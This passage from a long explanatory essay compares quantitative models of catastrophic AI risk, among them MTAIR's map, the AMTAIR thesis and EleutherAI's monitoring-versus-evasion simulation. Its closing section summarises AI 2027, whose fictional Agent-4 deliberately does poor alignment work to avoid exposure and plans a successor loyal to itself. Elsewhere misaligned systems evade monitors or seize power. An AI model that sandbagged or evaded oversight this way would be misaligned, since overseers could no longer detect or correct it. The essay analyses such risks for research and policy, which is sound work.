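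ASI-PATH has no value node, so it can't show whether an intervention is worth its cost. A catastrophe is difficult to price, since published values for preventing human extinction run from $600 trillion to infinity. Barrett and Baum suggest comparing what each option costs per percentage point of risk reduction. Suppose the review board costs $20 billion, including the value of the harmless research it prevents. That is about $5.6 billion per point. A $4 billion research programme that lowers the chance of failing to make goals safe from 0.5 to 0.45 would reduce the risk by about 0.9 points, at $4.6 billion per point. The research is slightly better value, although the board reduces the risk more.

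An intervention can also make a failure elsewhere in the tree more likely. Baum and colleagues point out that strict confinement may keep an AI from learning human values. In the example without a board, suppose confinement lowers the chance that containment fails from 0.4 to 0.3. If confinement has no effect on the AI's goals, the risk falls from 8.6 to 6.5 per cent. But if confinement also raises the chance of failing to make those goals safe from 0.5 to 0.7, the risk rises to 9.1 per cent.

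If those two cases are equally likely, confinement gives an average risk of 7.8 per cent and is worth using. A developer that could find out beforehand which case holds would use confinement only in the first, and the average risk would fall to 7.6 per cent. Research into which case holds can therefore reduce the risk by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Barrett and Baum recommend calculations of this kind to decide which uncertainties deserve study.

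### When other people respond

In the worked example, the review board exists as soon as the analyst switches it on. The tree has no event for whether a legislature creates the board or whether companies lobby against it, so the benefit of 3.6 points applies only if the attempt to set up the board succeeds.

Timing can also change the effect. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that an earlier seed AI would run on slower hardware and so be easier to contain, though its designers would have had less time to make it safe. A board that delayed the first seed AI might therefore make a hard takeoff more likely while giving safety researchers longer to prepare. The tree has no dates, so a modeller would have to work out both effects separately and adjust the probabilities by hand.

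A bigger difficulty is that ASI-PATH has no arrows for how rivals and targeted projects would react to an intervention. Barrett and Baum warn that regulation could leave risky research to continue in unregulated countries, and that covert sabotage by security agencies might slow a project but could make its leaders more determined and better at hiding. If the review board led developers abroad to start a project with a 0.25 chance of producing a seed AI, the chance that somebody builds one would be 0.55, not 0.4. Even if the foreign project used containment as often as projects under the board, the total risk would be 6.9 per cent, and the board's benefit would fall from 3.6 points to 1.7.

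Modellers could add rules for how rivals respond, or simulate each actor separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes both options but warns that modelling responses greatly increases the number of quantities to estimate. For the review board, a modeller would at least need to know which countries might host the displaced projects and how much containment those projects would use.

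## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) made a much larger map of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Its arrows lead from a race between AI developers to the end of human control over the future. But MTAIR has no equivalent of the five decision nodes in Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH. It represents some choices by companies and governments as uncertain events and omits others.

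### From a diagram of disputes to a model

The project grew out of a diagram that AI safety researchers Cottier and Shah published in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). The diagram was meant to show which disputed hypotheses underlie the different arguments about AI risk. One hypothesis is that today's machine learning techniques will scale to human-level intelligence. Arrows connect the hypotheses to the arguments, research approaches and scenarios that they make more or less plausible.

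Cottier and Shah left out some premises that people in AI safety seemed to agree on, including that AI will be deployed where a failure could be catastrophic. Carlsmith thought a similar claim, the deployment premise, needed a chapter of defence.

A commenter pointed out that the diagram covered only technical questions. It had no box for whether AI researchers will be cautious and competent by default, and it left out misuse of AI and the ways AI might make nuclear war more likely. A co-author of the diagram agreed that researchers' caution was a point of dispute, and said that others were working on larger models.

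MTAIR was one such model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project for a year, and members from outside the laboratory then continued it with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on long-term risks. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and Cottier joined the team. The team presented a preliminary version in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021), a series of eight posts, and then in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

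The team planned first to draw a qualitative map of the disputed questions and how they bear on one another. It would then ask experts for probabilities and turn the map into a quantitative model, using a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated risk is the share of runs that end in catastrophe.

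### How to read the map

The team drew the map in Analytica, Lumina's modelling software. Most of its symbols are variable nodes or modules. A variable node is an oval or rounded rectangle that stands for one uncertain quantity or disputed claim. A module has a bold outline and opens to show a smaller map inside. Small squares mark places where nodes combine through AND, OR or NOT, as in a fault tree. When a node matters in several modules, the team puts copies of it in those modules and italicizes the copies' names.

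As in influence diagrams generally, an arrow in the map shows what informs an estimate. Some arrows also represent causes, but the team states that the map is not a causal model.

Most of the map concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defines as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. The definition covers both single systems and many machines working together.

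### From the inputs to the two outcomes

The inputs on the left of the top-level diagram include progress in hardware, progress in neuroscience, what HLMI would require, and a node called "Race to HLMI". Another module contains arguments by analogy, such as inferring from human evolution how hard intelligence is to produce.

The inputs feed the middle of the map, which covers when and how people might build HLMI and how suddenly its abilities might grow. It also covers whether training might produce a system that pursues its own objectives, which the team calls mesa-optimization. Safety research, shown along the top, affects several of these modules.

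The middle modules lead to a node for misaligned HLMI, which occurs only if somebody builds HLMI, nobody finds a way to align it beforehand, and people can't correct it as they go along. Misalignment can then lead to either of the map's two final outcomes.

The first outcome is catastrophically misaligned HLMI, in which one project or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage and its aims are bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe. A project might be a team in a company, a state laboratory, an army or a rogue group.

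The second is loss of control, in which nobody gains that much power. It has three versions:

- In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, until civilisation has gone irreversibly wrong.
- In a correlated automation failure, many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from people.
- In "extreme Moloch", AI systems do what their owners want, but competition between the owners destroys most of what they value.

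The last version can happen without any technical failure. It depends entirely on how people and organisations behave toward one another, so better engineering would do less to prevent it than to prevent any other outcome on the map.

### Where the choices are

The table lists the choices that appear, or that a reader might expect to find, in the modules on paths to HLMI, safety research and failure modes.

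| Choice | Where it appears | How the team treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or states race to build HLMI | "Race to HLMI" | Chance node that changes budgets and the pace of research |
| A state pays for a large HLMI project | Budget for an HLMI project | Chance node |
| Society accepts brain emulation | The brain-emulation path to HLMI | Chance node |
| Funders spend more on safety research | "Investment effect" | Chance node that a funder could use as a switch |
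| People respond to a warning sign | "Extra time" | Chance node that affects only safety research |
| Governments adopt a governance agenda | Planned alongside the technical agendas | Undeveloped |
| Humanity agrees never to build HLMI | A possible reason why HLMI never arrives | Named but not modelled |
| A developer releases a dangerous system | Nowhere | No node |
| Governments stop a project from dominating | "Governing systems" | Chance node |
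| A project's members use HLMI to seize power | Catastrophically misaligned HLMI | Chance node |

The team describes the effects of a race, but not what would start or end one. If companies race, the budget for an HLMI project grows to a share of the world economy similar to that of technology firms' research budgets. If a government runs a large project, the budget rises to about 1 per cent of the richest country's GDP, in line with the Apollo and Manhattan projects. The team thinks a government project is especially likely if major states are racing.

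AI project budgets can't fall in the model. The team thought cuts were plausible but expected spending to recover before anyone reached high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The model therefore has no input for a government limit on the size of AI projects.

The map includes public resistance on only one path, brain emulation. A node for legal and social barriers can delay that path because many people find the idea disturbing or ethically doubtful. The deep learning path has no such node and requires only enough hardware and suitable data. AI companies are pursuing deep learning rather than brain emulation, so the map leaves out resistance where it would now matter most.

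The team originally planned to show governance agendas as well as technical ones, but the three approaches it describes in detail are all technical: iterated distillation and amplification, highly reliable agent designs, and tools for understanding what happens inside an AI system. The team also acknowledges that the model doesn't capture the possibility that humanity coordinates never to build HLMI. A ban, which is a separate factor in Cappelen and colleagues' model, is here at most an unstated part of the chance that HLMI never arrives.

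The "Extra time" node represents how a recognised warning, which the team calls a "fire alarm", can bring more money or new insights to safety research. The node speeds up safety research but doesn't slow the development of HLMI, so it couldn't represent a pause like the ones OpenAI made after the Hugging Face hack.

The model has no separate node for a developer's decision to release a system. It moves from the existence of HLMI to whether people can align or correct it. But the module on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) has an assumption about developers hidden in its criterion for success. IDA is a proposed way of training a capable AI under the supervision of a person helped by earlier versions of it. The team counts it as successful only if it is competitive, meaning it isn't too expensive to train, runs as well as other systems, and can reach any level of ability.

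A technique can be safe without being competitive. Requiring it to be competitive too makes sense if developers would otherwise choose a cheaper and less safe technique, which is Carlsmith's point about safe systems that cost more. A law that made everyone use the safe technique would weaken this requirement. To test such a law, a modeller would have to add a node for it, with an arrow to the node for whether IDA succeeds.

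### From a race to a catastrophe

The effect of a race passes through several modules. The figures in this example are made up, but the steps follow the map.

1. A race raises the budget for an HLMI project. Suppose that without a race the leading project can afford 1 per cent of the computing power that HLMI needs, and that a race multiplies its budget by ten, so that it can afford 10 per cent.
2. The budget divided by the price of computing gives the computing power available. If the price halves every two years and budgets otherwise stay the same, the project can afford HLMI after about 13 years without a race, or about 7 years with one. The map also has a race speed up the improvement of algorithms, which this example leaves out.
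3. HLMI arrives by a given path when both the hardware and the other requirements are in place, and the earliest path to succeed sets the date. Suppose that path is deep learning and that the data is ready in time.
4. The model compares this date with the date when safety research is ready. If IDA research needs 10 years, it is in time without a race but too late with one. A fire alarm that saved four years would bring it forward to year 6, just in time.
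5. If the research is late, HLMI is more likely to be incorrigible, meaning that people can't reliably correct it. In the example, suppose that it is certain to be incorrigible, that people then fail to correct its course with probability 0.6, and that nobody has aligned it beforehand with probability 0.9. The probability of misaligned HLMI is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
6. A misaligned HLMI causes the first kind of catastrophe if its project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the project is in a position to do so with probability 0.5, governments and others fail to prevent it with probability 0.8, and the HLMI seeks influence with probability 0.75. The product is 0.3, so the risk is 0.54 × 0.3, or about 16 per cent.

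If IDA also meets the team's other conditions and there is no race, people can correct the system and this risk disappears. All of these dates are uncertain, so in a real estimate a race would make safety research more likely to be late, but not certain to be.

In the model, loss of control can happen only if nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. When governments stop a misaligned project from gaining one, the world is therefore still exposed to loss of control. If a third of worlds with misaligned HLMI and no dominant project end in loss of control, that adds 0.54 × 0.7 × 1/3, or about 13 per cent, for a total risk of 29 per cent.

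If governments always prevented a decisive strategic advantage, the first risk would fall from 16 per cent to zero, but the second would rise from 13 to 18 per cent. The total would fall by 11 percentage points, not the 16 a government would expect if it considered only the first risk.

The size of the leader's head start also matters here. One route to a decisive strategic advantage is for a project to grow until it accounts for more than half of the world economy. If it begins at 1 per cent and doubles every month while the rest of the economy stands still, this takes nearly seven months. The team proposes estimating the project's lead from those of past large engineering projects. But a lead also depends on current decisions, such as whether the leader pauses or a government restricts its rivals' access to chips.

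### What an arrow can tell a government

The team hoped the map would help people make decisions. In the team's example, someone considering an alignment strategy could see how the value of investing in it changes if hardware improves faster. That use is reasonable, since funding researchers plausibly makes research finish sooner, but not every arrow in the map leads from a cause to its effect.

Some people argue that if HLMI were close, AI would already be disrupting the economy more than it is. The project's model lets a user who accepts this argument lower the probability of very early dates. The lack of disruption is evidence about when HLMI will arrive, but it doesn't delay HLMI. For example, if a government paid firms to keep workers whom AI could replace, a forecaster who saw only the stable labour market would predict a later date, but HLMI would still arrive at the same time.

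The arrow from a race is harder to interpret because a race can both add to the risk of catastrophe and be evidence that HLMI is near, since companies and states may race because they have learned that it is. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that HLMI is equally likely to be near or far, and that a race begins with probability 0.8 if it is near and 0.2 if it is far. Without a race, the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if HLMI is near and 10 per cent if it is far. A race adds 5 percentage points to the risk in either case.

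| | Risk when an outsider observes it | Risk when a government brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 31% | 25% |
| No race | 14% | 20% |
| Difference | 17 points | 5 points |

An outsider who sees a race should infer that HLMI is probably near, and that inference accounts for most of the difference in the first column. A treaty that prevents the race doesn't delay HLMI, so it lowers risk by only 5 points. A minister who read the arrow as causal would expect the treaty to lower risk by more than three times as much as it would.

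Cutting the arrows that lead into the race would correct this only if the map showed what causes races. The team drew the race as an input to the rest of the model. If no arrow leads into it, there is nothing to cut, and the software would give the same answer whether somebody observes a race or intervenes to start or stop one. To separate the two columns, a modeller would have to add a node for how near HLMI is, with arrows to both the race and the catastrophe.

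A government could still use parts of the chain to estimate what a spending limit would do, once it had added the limit to the model, because larger budgets buy more computing power and more computing power makes some kinds of AI possible sooner. To decide whether to impose the limit, it would also need to consider the downsides, such as lost or delayed medical research, because the map mainly outputs probabilities of catastrophe and doesn't rank options.

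### Faults and objections

The team said at the outset that the model was already wrong and asked readers to show where. Of the faults the team itself named, the most important for strategic choices is that the graph can't contain loops. The team's example is AI that raises economic growth before HLMI arrives and so increases the money available for AI. A race is also a loop, since each company's spending gives its rivals a reason to spend more. A modeller can get around this by using a separate node for each year, but this makes the graph much larger.

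The team also thought that its treatment of loss of control was too binary. The model doesn't include recovery from a temporary loss of control, or worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. It therefore can't represent a government that loses control and later regains it, or a company whose safe systems help to restrain someone else's dangerous ones.

The section on safety research was the least finished. The team wasn't sure how some research agendas were supposed to reduce the risk, or how to represent research that falls short of its goal but produces something useful. The team asked researchers to explain what success would look like and how long it might take.

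The timeline is subject to two errors that push in opposite directions. If a modeller estimates dates for several paths to HLMI and takes the earliest, that date is likely to be too early, because the earliest estimate is often one that was too optimistic. When a path needs several components, taking the date of the last one is likely to give a result that is too late. The team didn't know which error was larger, so it didn't correct for either.

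Some readers of the posts wanted the model to include more paths to advanced AI. One proposed training a neural network to imitate recordings of human brain activity, and the team conceded that its model handled approaches between its main categories poorly. Another reader, who worked on the safety of brain-like AI, said that his research would matter if developers took that path, whenever that happened. A team member agreed that calendar time is often not the best way to judge a research agenda. Developers help to decide which path AI takes, and a government could fund one path over another, so this objection also concerns their choices.

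The project sought feedback as one of its main aims but received little. About four years after the series was published, its index page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, showed 26 comments on the eight posts, with none on the posts about failure modes or expert estimates. The part of the map where governments try to stop a dangerous project therefore received less public scrutiny than the part about evolution and computing power.

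One enthusiastic reader thought people struggled to finish the series because it was so long and dense, and suggested an interactive website where visitors could enter their own numbers. The team replied that the software could already do this, and that they had built a dashboard but were saving it for the quantitative stage.

### The missing numbers

The team did sketch some calculations, mostly about when HLMI might arrive. One compares HLMI with three other ambitious scientific projects: harnessing nuclear energy, curing cancer and creating the internet. Two of the three succeeded in a total of about 88 years of effort, a rate of roughly 2.3 per cent a year. The team then lowers the yearly chance as failed attempts accumulate, using the formula 1 / (Y + m), where Y is the number of years people have tried and m is a constant fitted to the initial rate. With Y at 66 and m at 44, the chance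 of HLMI in 2022 comes to about 0.9 per cent.

The team presented these figures as examples of the method. The figures also have the behaviour of governments and companies built in, because the success rate of past projects already reflects whatever support or opposition those projects faced. An analyst therefore can't use the 0.9 per cent to work out what would happen if a government banned the research.

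The team planned to get most of the other numbers by asking experts, a process known as elicitation. It soon found that experts might not be answering the same question. For example, experts asked when HLMI will arrive may understand the term differently, or may reject the concept. The team therefore decided to learn how experts think about the subject before asking for probabilities.

The project's main technique was the pile sort, which sociologists and anthropologists use. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them however seems useful, and explains the choices aloud. The expert can add new cards or put copies of one card in several groups. The team hoped to compare the results to find where people disagreed about the structure of the problem and where they disagreed only about quantities. When the team described the technique in 2021, it had tested pile sorts internally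 but not with outside experts.

Choosing the experts was also difficult, because machine learning researchers may have poor forecasting records and good forecasters may not understand the question. The team considered combining the two groups. Questions about races and treaties would presumably also require people who study companies and governments, but the specialists the team named as examples worked on AI safety, machine learning, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.

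The team also wanted the final figures to reflect doubts about the whole exercise, which it called meta-uncertainties. These included whether anyone can forecast so far ahead, whether the model had the right structure, and whether it had missed something important. Accounting for these doubts might widen the range around every result, but a government couldn't use them to identify which arrow in the model was wrong.

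The 2022 summary report describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can take probabilities as inputs. The project doesn't appear to have published a completed quantitative model with expert estimates, so anyone who wants a risk estimate from MTAIR's map has to supply the probabilities, including the chance of a race. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* later addressed how to automate this kind of work. In 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their main quantities as contested.

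## Networks and simulations in which a policy can be switched on

In his master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Valentin Meyer tried to automate both drawing a map like MTAIR's and filling in its probabilities. His system, AMTAIR, uses language models to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each uncertain variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. A user can then change a table to represent a policy and recalculate the risk.

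In *Dynamical models of AI governability*, the AI research group EleutherAI wrote equations for a race between AI systems and the people trying to oversee them, and ran the equations forward in time.

### From a written argument to a network

The thesis chapter on the system's design, *AMTAIR*, describes five steps:

1. The program converts a document into a standard format and picks out the passages that contain arguments.
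2. A language model lists the argument's claims in an outline, with each cause indented beneath its effect. The program turns the outline into a list of questions, one for each probability the network needs, and the language model answers them from the text.
3. The program checks the result for errors, such as loops in the graph or probabilities that don't sum to 1.
4. It builds the network and its probability tables.
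5. It draws an interactive diagram, coloured by probability.

A person can correct the outline before the language model adds any numbers. Meyer separates the two steps because leaving out a cause is a different mistake from giving it the wrong probability.

The numbers are harder to get, because a variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination, and few authors supply them all. The language model therefore has to turn words into numbers. In a test case about a wet lawn, the text said that people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains, and the system put the probability of the sprinkler running in the rain at 0.01. Another reader might have chosen 0.1 or 0.2. Where information is missing, the program assumes as little as possible, which means even odds for a yes-or-no question with no other clues.

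### Carlsmith's argument as a network

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* had already turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, partly to estimate the value of policies. AMTAIR's version has 23 variables joined by 29 arrows, and the program generated more than 100 probability questions for it.

Unlike Carlsmith's six premises, the network gives the decision to deploy a dangerous system its own variable, with the values "deploy" and "withhold". It is still a chance node, despite the name "Deployment_Decisions". Its probabilities depend on how strong the incentives to build APS systems are and whether the AI deceives people:

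| Probability of deployment | AI deceives people | AI doesn't deceive people |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Weak incentives | 0.60 | 0.30 |

This table comes close to separating developers who deploy by mistake from those who gamble or give in to pressure. Ending the deception lowers the probability of deployment by 15 or 30 percentage points, while weakening the incentives lowers it by 30 or 45. Carlsmith's premises don't include the table's four probabilities, so the language model presumably inferred them. A government that used the table to prioritize reducing competition over improving tests would then be relying on the model's guesses.

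Other figures in the network contradict each other. The network puts the overall probability of human disempowerment at 20.8 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe given disempowerment at 95 per cent. These imply a catastrophe risk of about 20 per cent, but the network lists it as 5 per cent. The 20.8 is the product of Carlsmith's first three premises, whereas his figure for disempowerment is 5.4 per cent, so the language model seems to have copied the running product from the wrong step. Each variable's probabilities sum to 1, so checking for that wouldn't catch the contradiction.

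### Switching on a policy

Meyer's main example of a policy is a law that requires developers to obtain a safety certificate before deployment. Without the law, the probability that a developer deploys a misaligned system is 0.7. With it, the probability falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

The thesis uses this to illustrate how an analyst might evaluate the law. An analyst couldn't run it on the published network, because the deployment table has no entry for whether the system is misaligned. They would first have to add an arrow from misalignment to deployment, or decide how certification changes each of the four existing entries.

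A smaller network, with made-up numbers, shows how the calculation works. Competition between developers is strong with probability 0.7 and weak with probability 0.3. The developer deploys with these probabilities:

| | Strong competition | Weak competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Certification | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

Without a policy, the overall figure is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. As in the first section, the chance of misalignment and the chance that a deployed misaligned system causes a catastrophe are both 0.4, so the risk is again 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 10.4 per cent.

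A treaty that guaranteed weak competition would be an intervention on the competition variable. The analyst sets that variable to "weak", reads 0.3 from the deployment table and gets a risk of 4.8 per cent. Certification replaces the deployment table and does not change the competition variable. The risk is then 0.4 × 0.17 × 0.4, or 2.7 per cent, so certification looks like the better policy.

Both answers depend on the two figures of 0.4 staying the same once the policy is in force. Certification could easily change them. Developers who need a certificate might work harder on alignment, and if that lowered the probability of misalignment to 0.25, the risk would be 1.7 per cent. But the misaligned systems that pass the tests may be the ones best at hiding their aims, and customers may trust a certified system with more power. If the probability that a misaligned certified system causes a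 catastrophe rose to 0.7, the risk would be 4.8 per cent, the same as with the treaty. In this example certification always helps, since even a probability of 1 would give a risk of only 6.8 per cent. The network can't show which policy is better, however, without estimates of how people will respond to each.

Meyer suggests testing a policy on networks extracted from several experts' arguments, to see whether it reduces the risk in all of them. This would help when experts disagree about the world as it is. But an analyst who changed only the deployment table in every network would still miss the problem with certification.

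In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer considers the objection that Bayesian networks leave out feedback loops and institutional responses. Meyer replies that a network at least makes what it includes explicit, and that other methods, such as simulations, can cover what it omits. The reply is fair, but readers can easily overlook a missing arrow unless they already suspect it should be there.

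### How accurate the extraction is

An appendix to the thesis, *The Validation Frontier*, reports accuracy figures for AMTAIR. For well-structured arguments, the extracted graphs scored about 0.75 to 0.80 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. The extracted probabilities were within 0.15 of experts' estimates in 70 per cent of cases.

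These figures need caution because the appendix doesn't give the number of arguments behind them, and the *AMTAIR* chapter calls comprehensive validation future work, describing what an assessment "would likely reveal". The thesis gives more detail about a comparison between two people who independently extracted networks from a paper on the risks of near-term AI. Each took four to six hours, while the system took less than two minutes. The two people largely agreed about what causes what, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

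With an error of 0.15, the true probability of deployment under certification could be 0.32 instead of 0.17, which would raise the risk in the small example to 5.1 per cent, nearly double the original answer. All of these comparisons measure only whether a network matches the text it came from, so a network that copied Carlsmith's argument perfectly would also copy any errors in it. The thesis doesn't test the network's policy forecasts against what happened after any real policy.

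### A simulation of the oversight race

EleutherAI's simulation starts from the fact that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. It tracks whether cooperative or uncooperative work comes to dominate. Cooperative work produces systems that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative work tends to produce systems that resist oversight.

Its main quantities, with simplified symbols, are:

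| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u and c | The uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labour, which sum to 1 |
| h | Human labour relative to AI labour |
| b | Known types of misbehaviour that developers haven't fixed |
| s | Known types that they have fixed |
| e | Ways for misbehaviour to escape notice |

The share of misbehaviour that developers notice is (b + s) / (b + s + e). The share they have fixed is f = s / (b + s + e), and only f limits uncooperative labour.

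The simulation measures time by the growth of AI labour, so it doesn't need a forecast of how many years that growth will take. A dash after a symbol means its rate of change on this clock:

- G = kc + jh + ru
- F = c + h + ru − δfG
- u′ = γ((1 − f)G / F − u)
- h′ = −h
- b′ = M / F − ρb − b
- s′ = ρb − s
- e′ = E / F − e
- M = m(c + h/a)
- E = pF + vmu

G is the uncooperative labour that would appear if none of it were stopped. Part of it is leakage, the uncooperative systems that cooperative AI and people produce by accident, at rates k and j. The rest comes from uncooperative labour reproducing itself, and r = 1 means it does so as well as cooperative labour. Fixes intercept a fraction f of G. They destroy a fraction δ of what they intercept and make the rest cooperative. F is the total new labour, and γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones.

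The other equations describe how monitoring competes with evasion. People and cooperative AI discover misbehaviour at a rate set by m, and the parameter a adjusts for how good AI is at this work compared with people. Developers fix known problems at rate ρ. New ways to escape notice appear as AI grows more complex (p), and uncooperative systems also create them deliberately (v).

A simplified case shows why the fixes matter so much. Suppose human labour has become negligible, r is 1, and the fixes redirect labour without destroying any. If f stays constant, the uncooperative share settles at

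u = k(1 − f) / (f + k(1 − f))

With 5 per cent leakage and fixes that cover 30 per cent of misbehaviour, about 10 per cent of AI labour ends up uncooperative. If the fixes cover only 15 per cent, the uncooperative share is about 22 per cent. In the full simulation, coverage changes over time, because more uncooperative labour means more evasion and less monitoring. The fixes then cover less misbehaviour, and the uncooperative share rises further. Feedback loops like this are as hard to represent in a Bayesian network as in MTAIR's map.

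### What the simulation predicts

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share begins at 5 per cent and settles at about 25 per cent. It passes 10 per cent roughly 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats 10 per cent as the start of high risk. The estimates are very uncertain, so EleutherAI also ran the simulation with many combinations of values, and about 35 per cent of those runs ended well.

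Roughly tripling the monitoring effort would keep the uncooperative share of the labour below 10 per cent, as would making fixes about six times faster. Even extremely fast fixes would leave the share at about 8 per cent, because developers can't fix what they haven't noticed.

The chance of a good outcome rises from 35 to 60 per cent if developers see no more misbehaviour when AI labour matches human labour than they see today, and falls to 29 per cent if they see more. But for every good run there is a bad one with almost the same observed misbehaviour, so seeing little misbehaviour doesn't prove that things are going well.

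EleutherAI's conclusion that developers invest far too little in safety depends heavily on an assumption that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself this way, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5 per cent instead of 25, and the case for tripling the monitoring effort would be much weaker.

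### Choices as settings and as rules

No developer or government makes decisions in this simulation. Developers appear only through constants, such as how much they monitor and how quickly they fix problems, and governments don't appear. EleutherAI calls this a static policy environment. It acknowledges that visible, large-scale misbehaviour could lead people to move resources from AI development to safety, but the equations don't include this.

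A user can still switch on a policy by moving a slider, for example to triple the monitoring effort, which then stays at that level regardless of how things go. EleutherAI had to enter a choice by hand like this when it tried to reproduce the slowdown in the AI 2027 scenario. With the very high leakage it attributed to that scenario, monitoring and fixes together had to become about 30 times more effective to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10 per cent. EleutherAI found this plausible because slowing AI progress tenfold would give developers ten times as long to find and fix problems at each stage, and ten times the spending might produce about three times the results. The calculation gives a rough size for the effort required but doesn't predict whether a company would make it.

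A modeller could replace the constant with a rule that responds to observed misbehaviour. In the simplified case, for example, fixes might cover 15 per cent of misbehaviour until the observed amount reaches 5 per cent of AI labour, at which point a government would make developers double that coverage. If developers notice half of all misbehaviour, the rule takes effect when the uncooperative share reaches 10 per cent. With EleutherAI's value for γ, that happens after about one and a half doublings of AI labour. The share then stays near 10 per cent instead of rising to 22 per cent.

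If the law takes ten months to come into force, the share reaches about 14.5 per cent before it does, because AI labour doubles 2.4 times a year on EleutherAI's central estimate. If developers notice only a fifth of the misbehaviour, the observed amount never exceeds 4.4 per cent, so the government never acts. The simulation can show both problems, which a network with a fixed probability of regulation would miss, though the threshold and the delay are the modeller's guesses.

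### Evidence for the simulation

EleutherAI based its starting values partly on published data. Observed misbehaviour is about 2.5 per cent today, and EleutherAI assumes that developers notice half of all misbehaviour, so it sets the initial uncooperative share at 5 per cent. It says that several other important values, including the leakage rate for AI systems, rest on weak evidence and broad theoretical arguments.

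The simulation implies that newer audits of an old AI system should find misbehaviour that earlier audits missed. This prediction has some support, because EleutherAI found this pattern in the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, but anyone who expected auditing tools to improve would have predicted the same thing. The finding doesn't test whether the uncooperative share will reach 25 per cent, or whether tripling the monitoring effort would prevent it.

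As a better check, EleutherAI proposes that developers preserve old models and records of how they were used, and audit the models again as methods improve. If new audits eventually stopped finding more misbehaviour in an old model, the total found would be close to the true amount. Researchers could then work out how much the original audits had missed and correct the simulation's starting values. To write a realistic rule for how governments act in the simulation, they would need different evidence, such as how long past regulators took to act after a warning.

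## AI 2027 and its race and slowdown endings

Unlike EleutherAI's simulation, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes companies and governments that make decisions. Its main actors are a fictional American company called OpenBrain, its Chinese rival DeepCent, and the governments behind them. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI system that may be misaligned, and each result leads to a different ending. In the race ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, AI helps end poverty, and people begin to settle the solar system.

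Two of AI 2027's five authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had also reviewed Carlsmith's report. The overall probabilities they gave in their reviews cover any catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, so they don't show how likely either ending is.

### From 2025 to the vote

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, because each such system speeds up work on the next. By March 2027 it has Agent-3, which writes code better and faster than the best human programmers. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. With 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running, the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

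Governments make several large choices in AI 2027. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. In February 2027 the US President decides against nationalising OpenBrain, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in response. In August China tries and fails to interest American diplomats in an AI arms control treaty. AI 2027 doesn't branch at any of these points, so it doesn't show what would have happened if, for example, the President had agreed to talks in August.

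Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and its trainers could check its honesty only in a few areas. It wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it barely cares what people want. It deliberately does poor work on any alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

OpenBrain's staff don't know any of this, but they have some clues. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work unrelated to either. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models also suggest that OpenBrain's methods wouldn't reliably detect or remove such scheming if it existed.

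The evidence is circumstantial. The probes often give false alarms, and the experiments show only that OpenBrain could have missed a problem. The safety team nevertheless writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more, and a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to manage OpenBrain jointly.

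The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents say that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that if OpenBrain slows down, America will lose its lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a treaty at the last minute. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that gives Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

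The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. If the same ten people vote each time, only two of them need to change sides. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are already present before the story splits. The scenario therefore offers little guidance on how to persuade a real committee to slow down.

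### After a vote to continue

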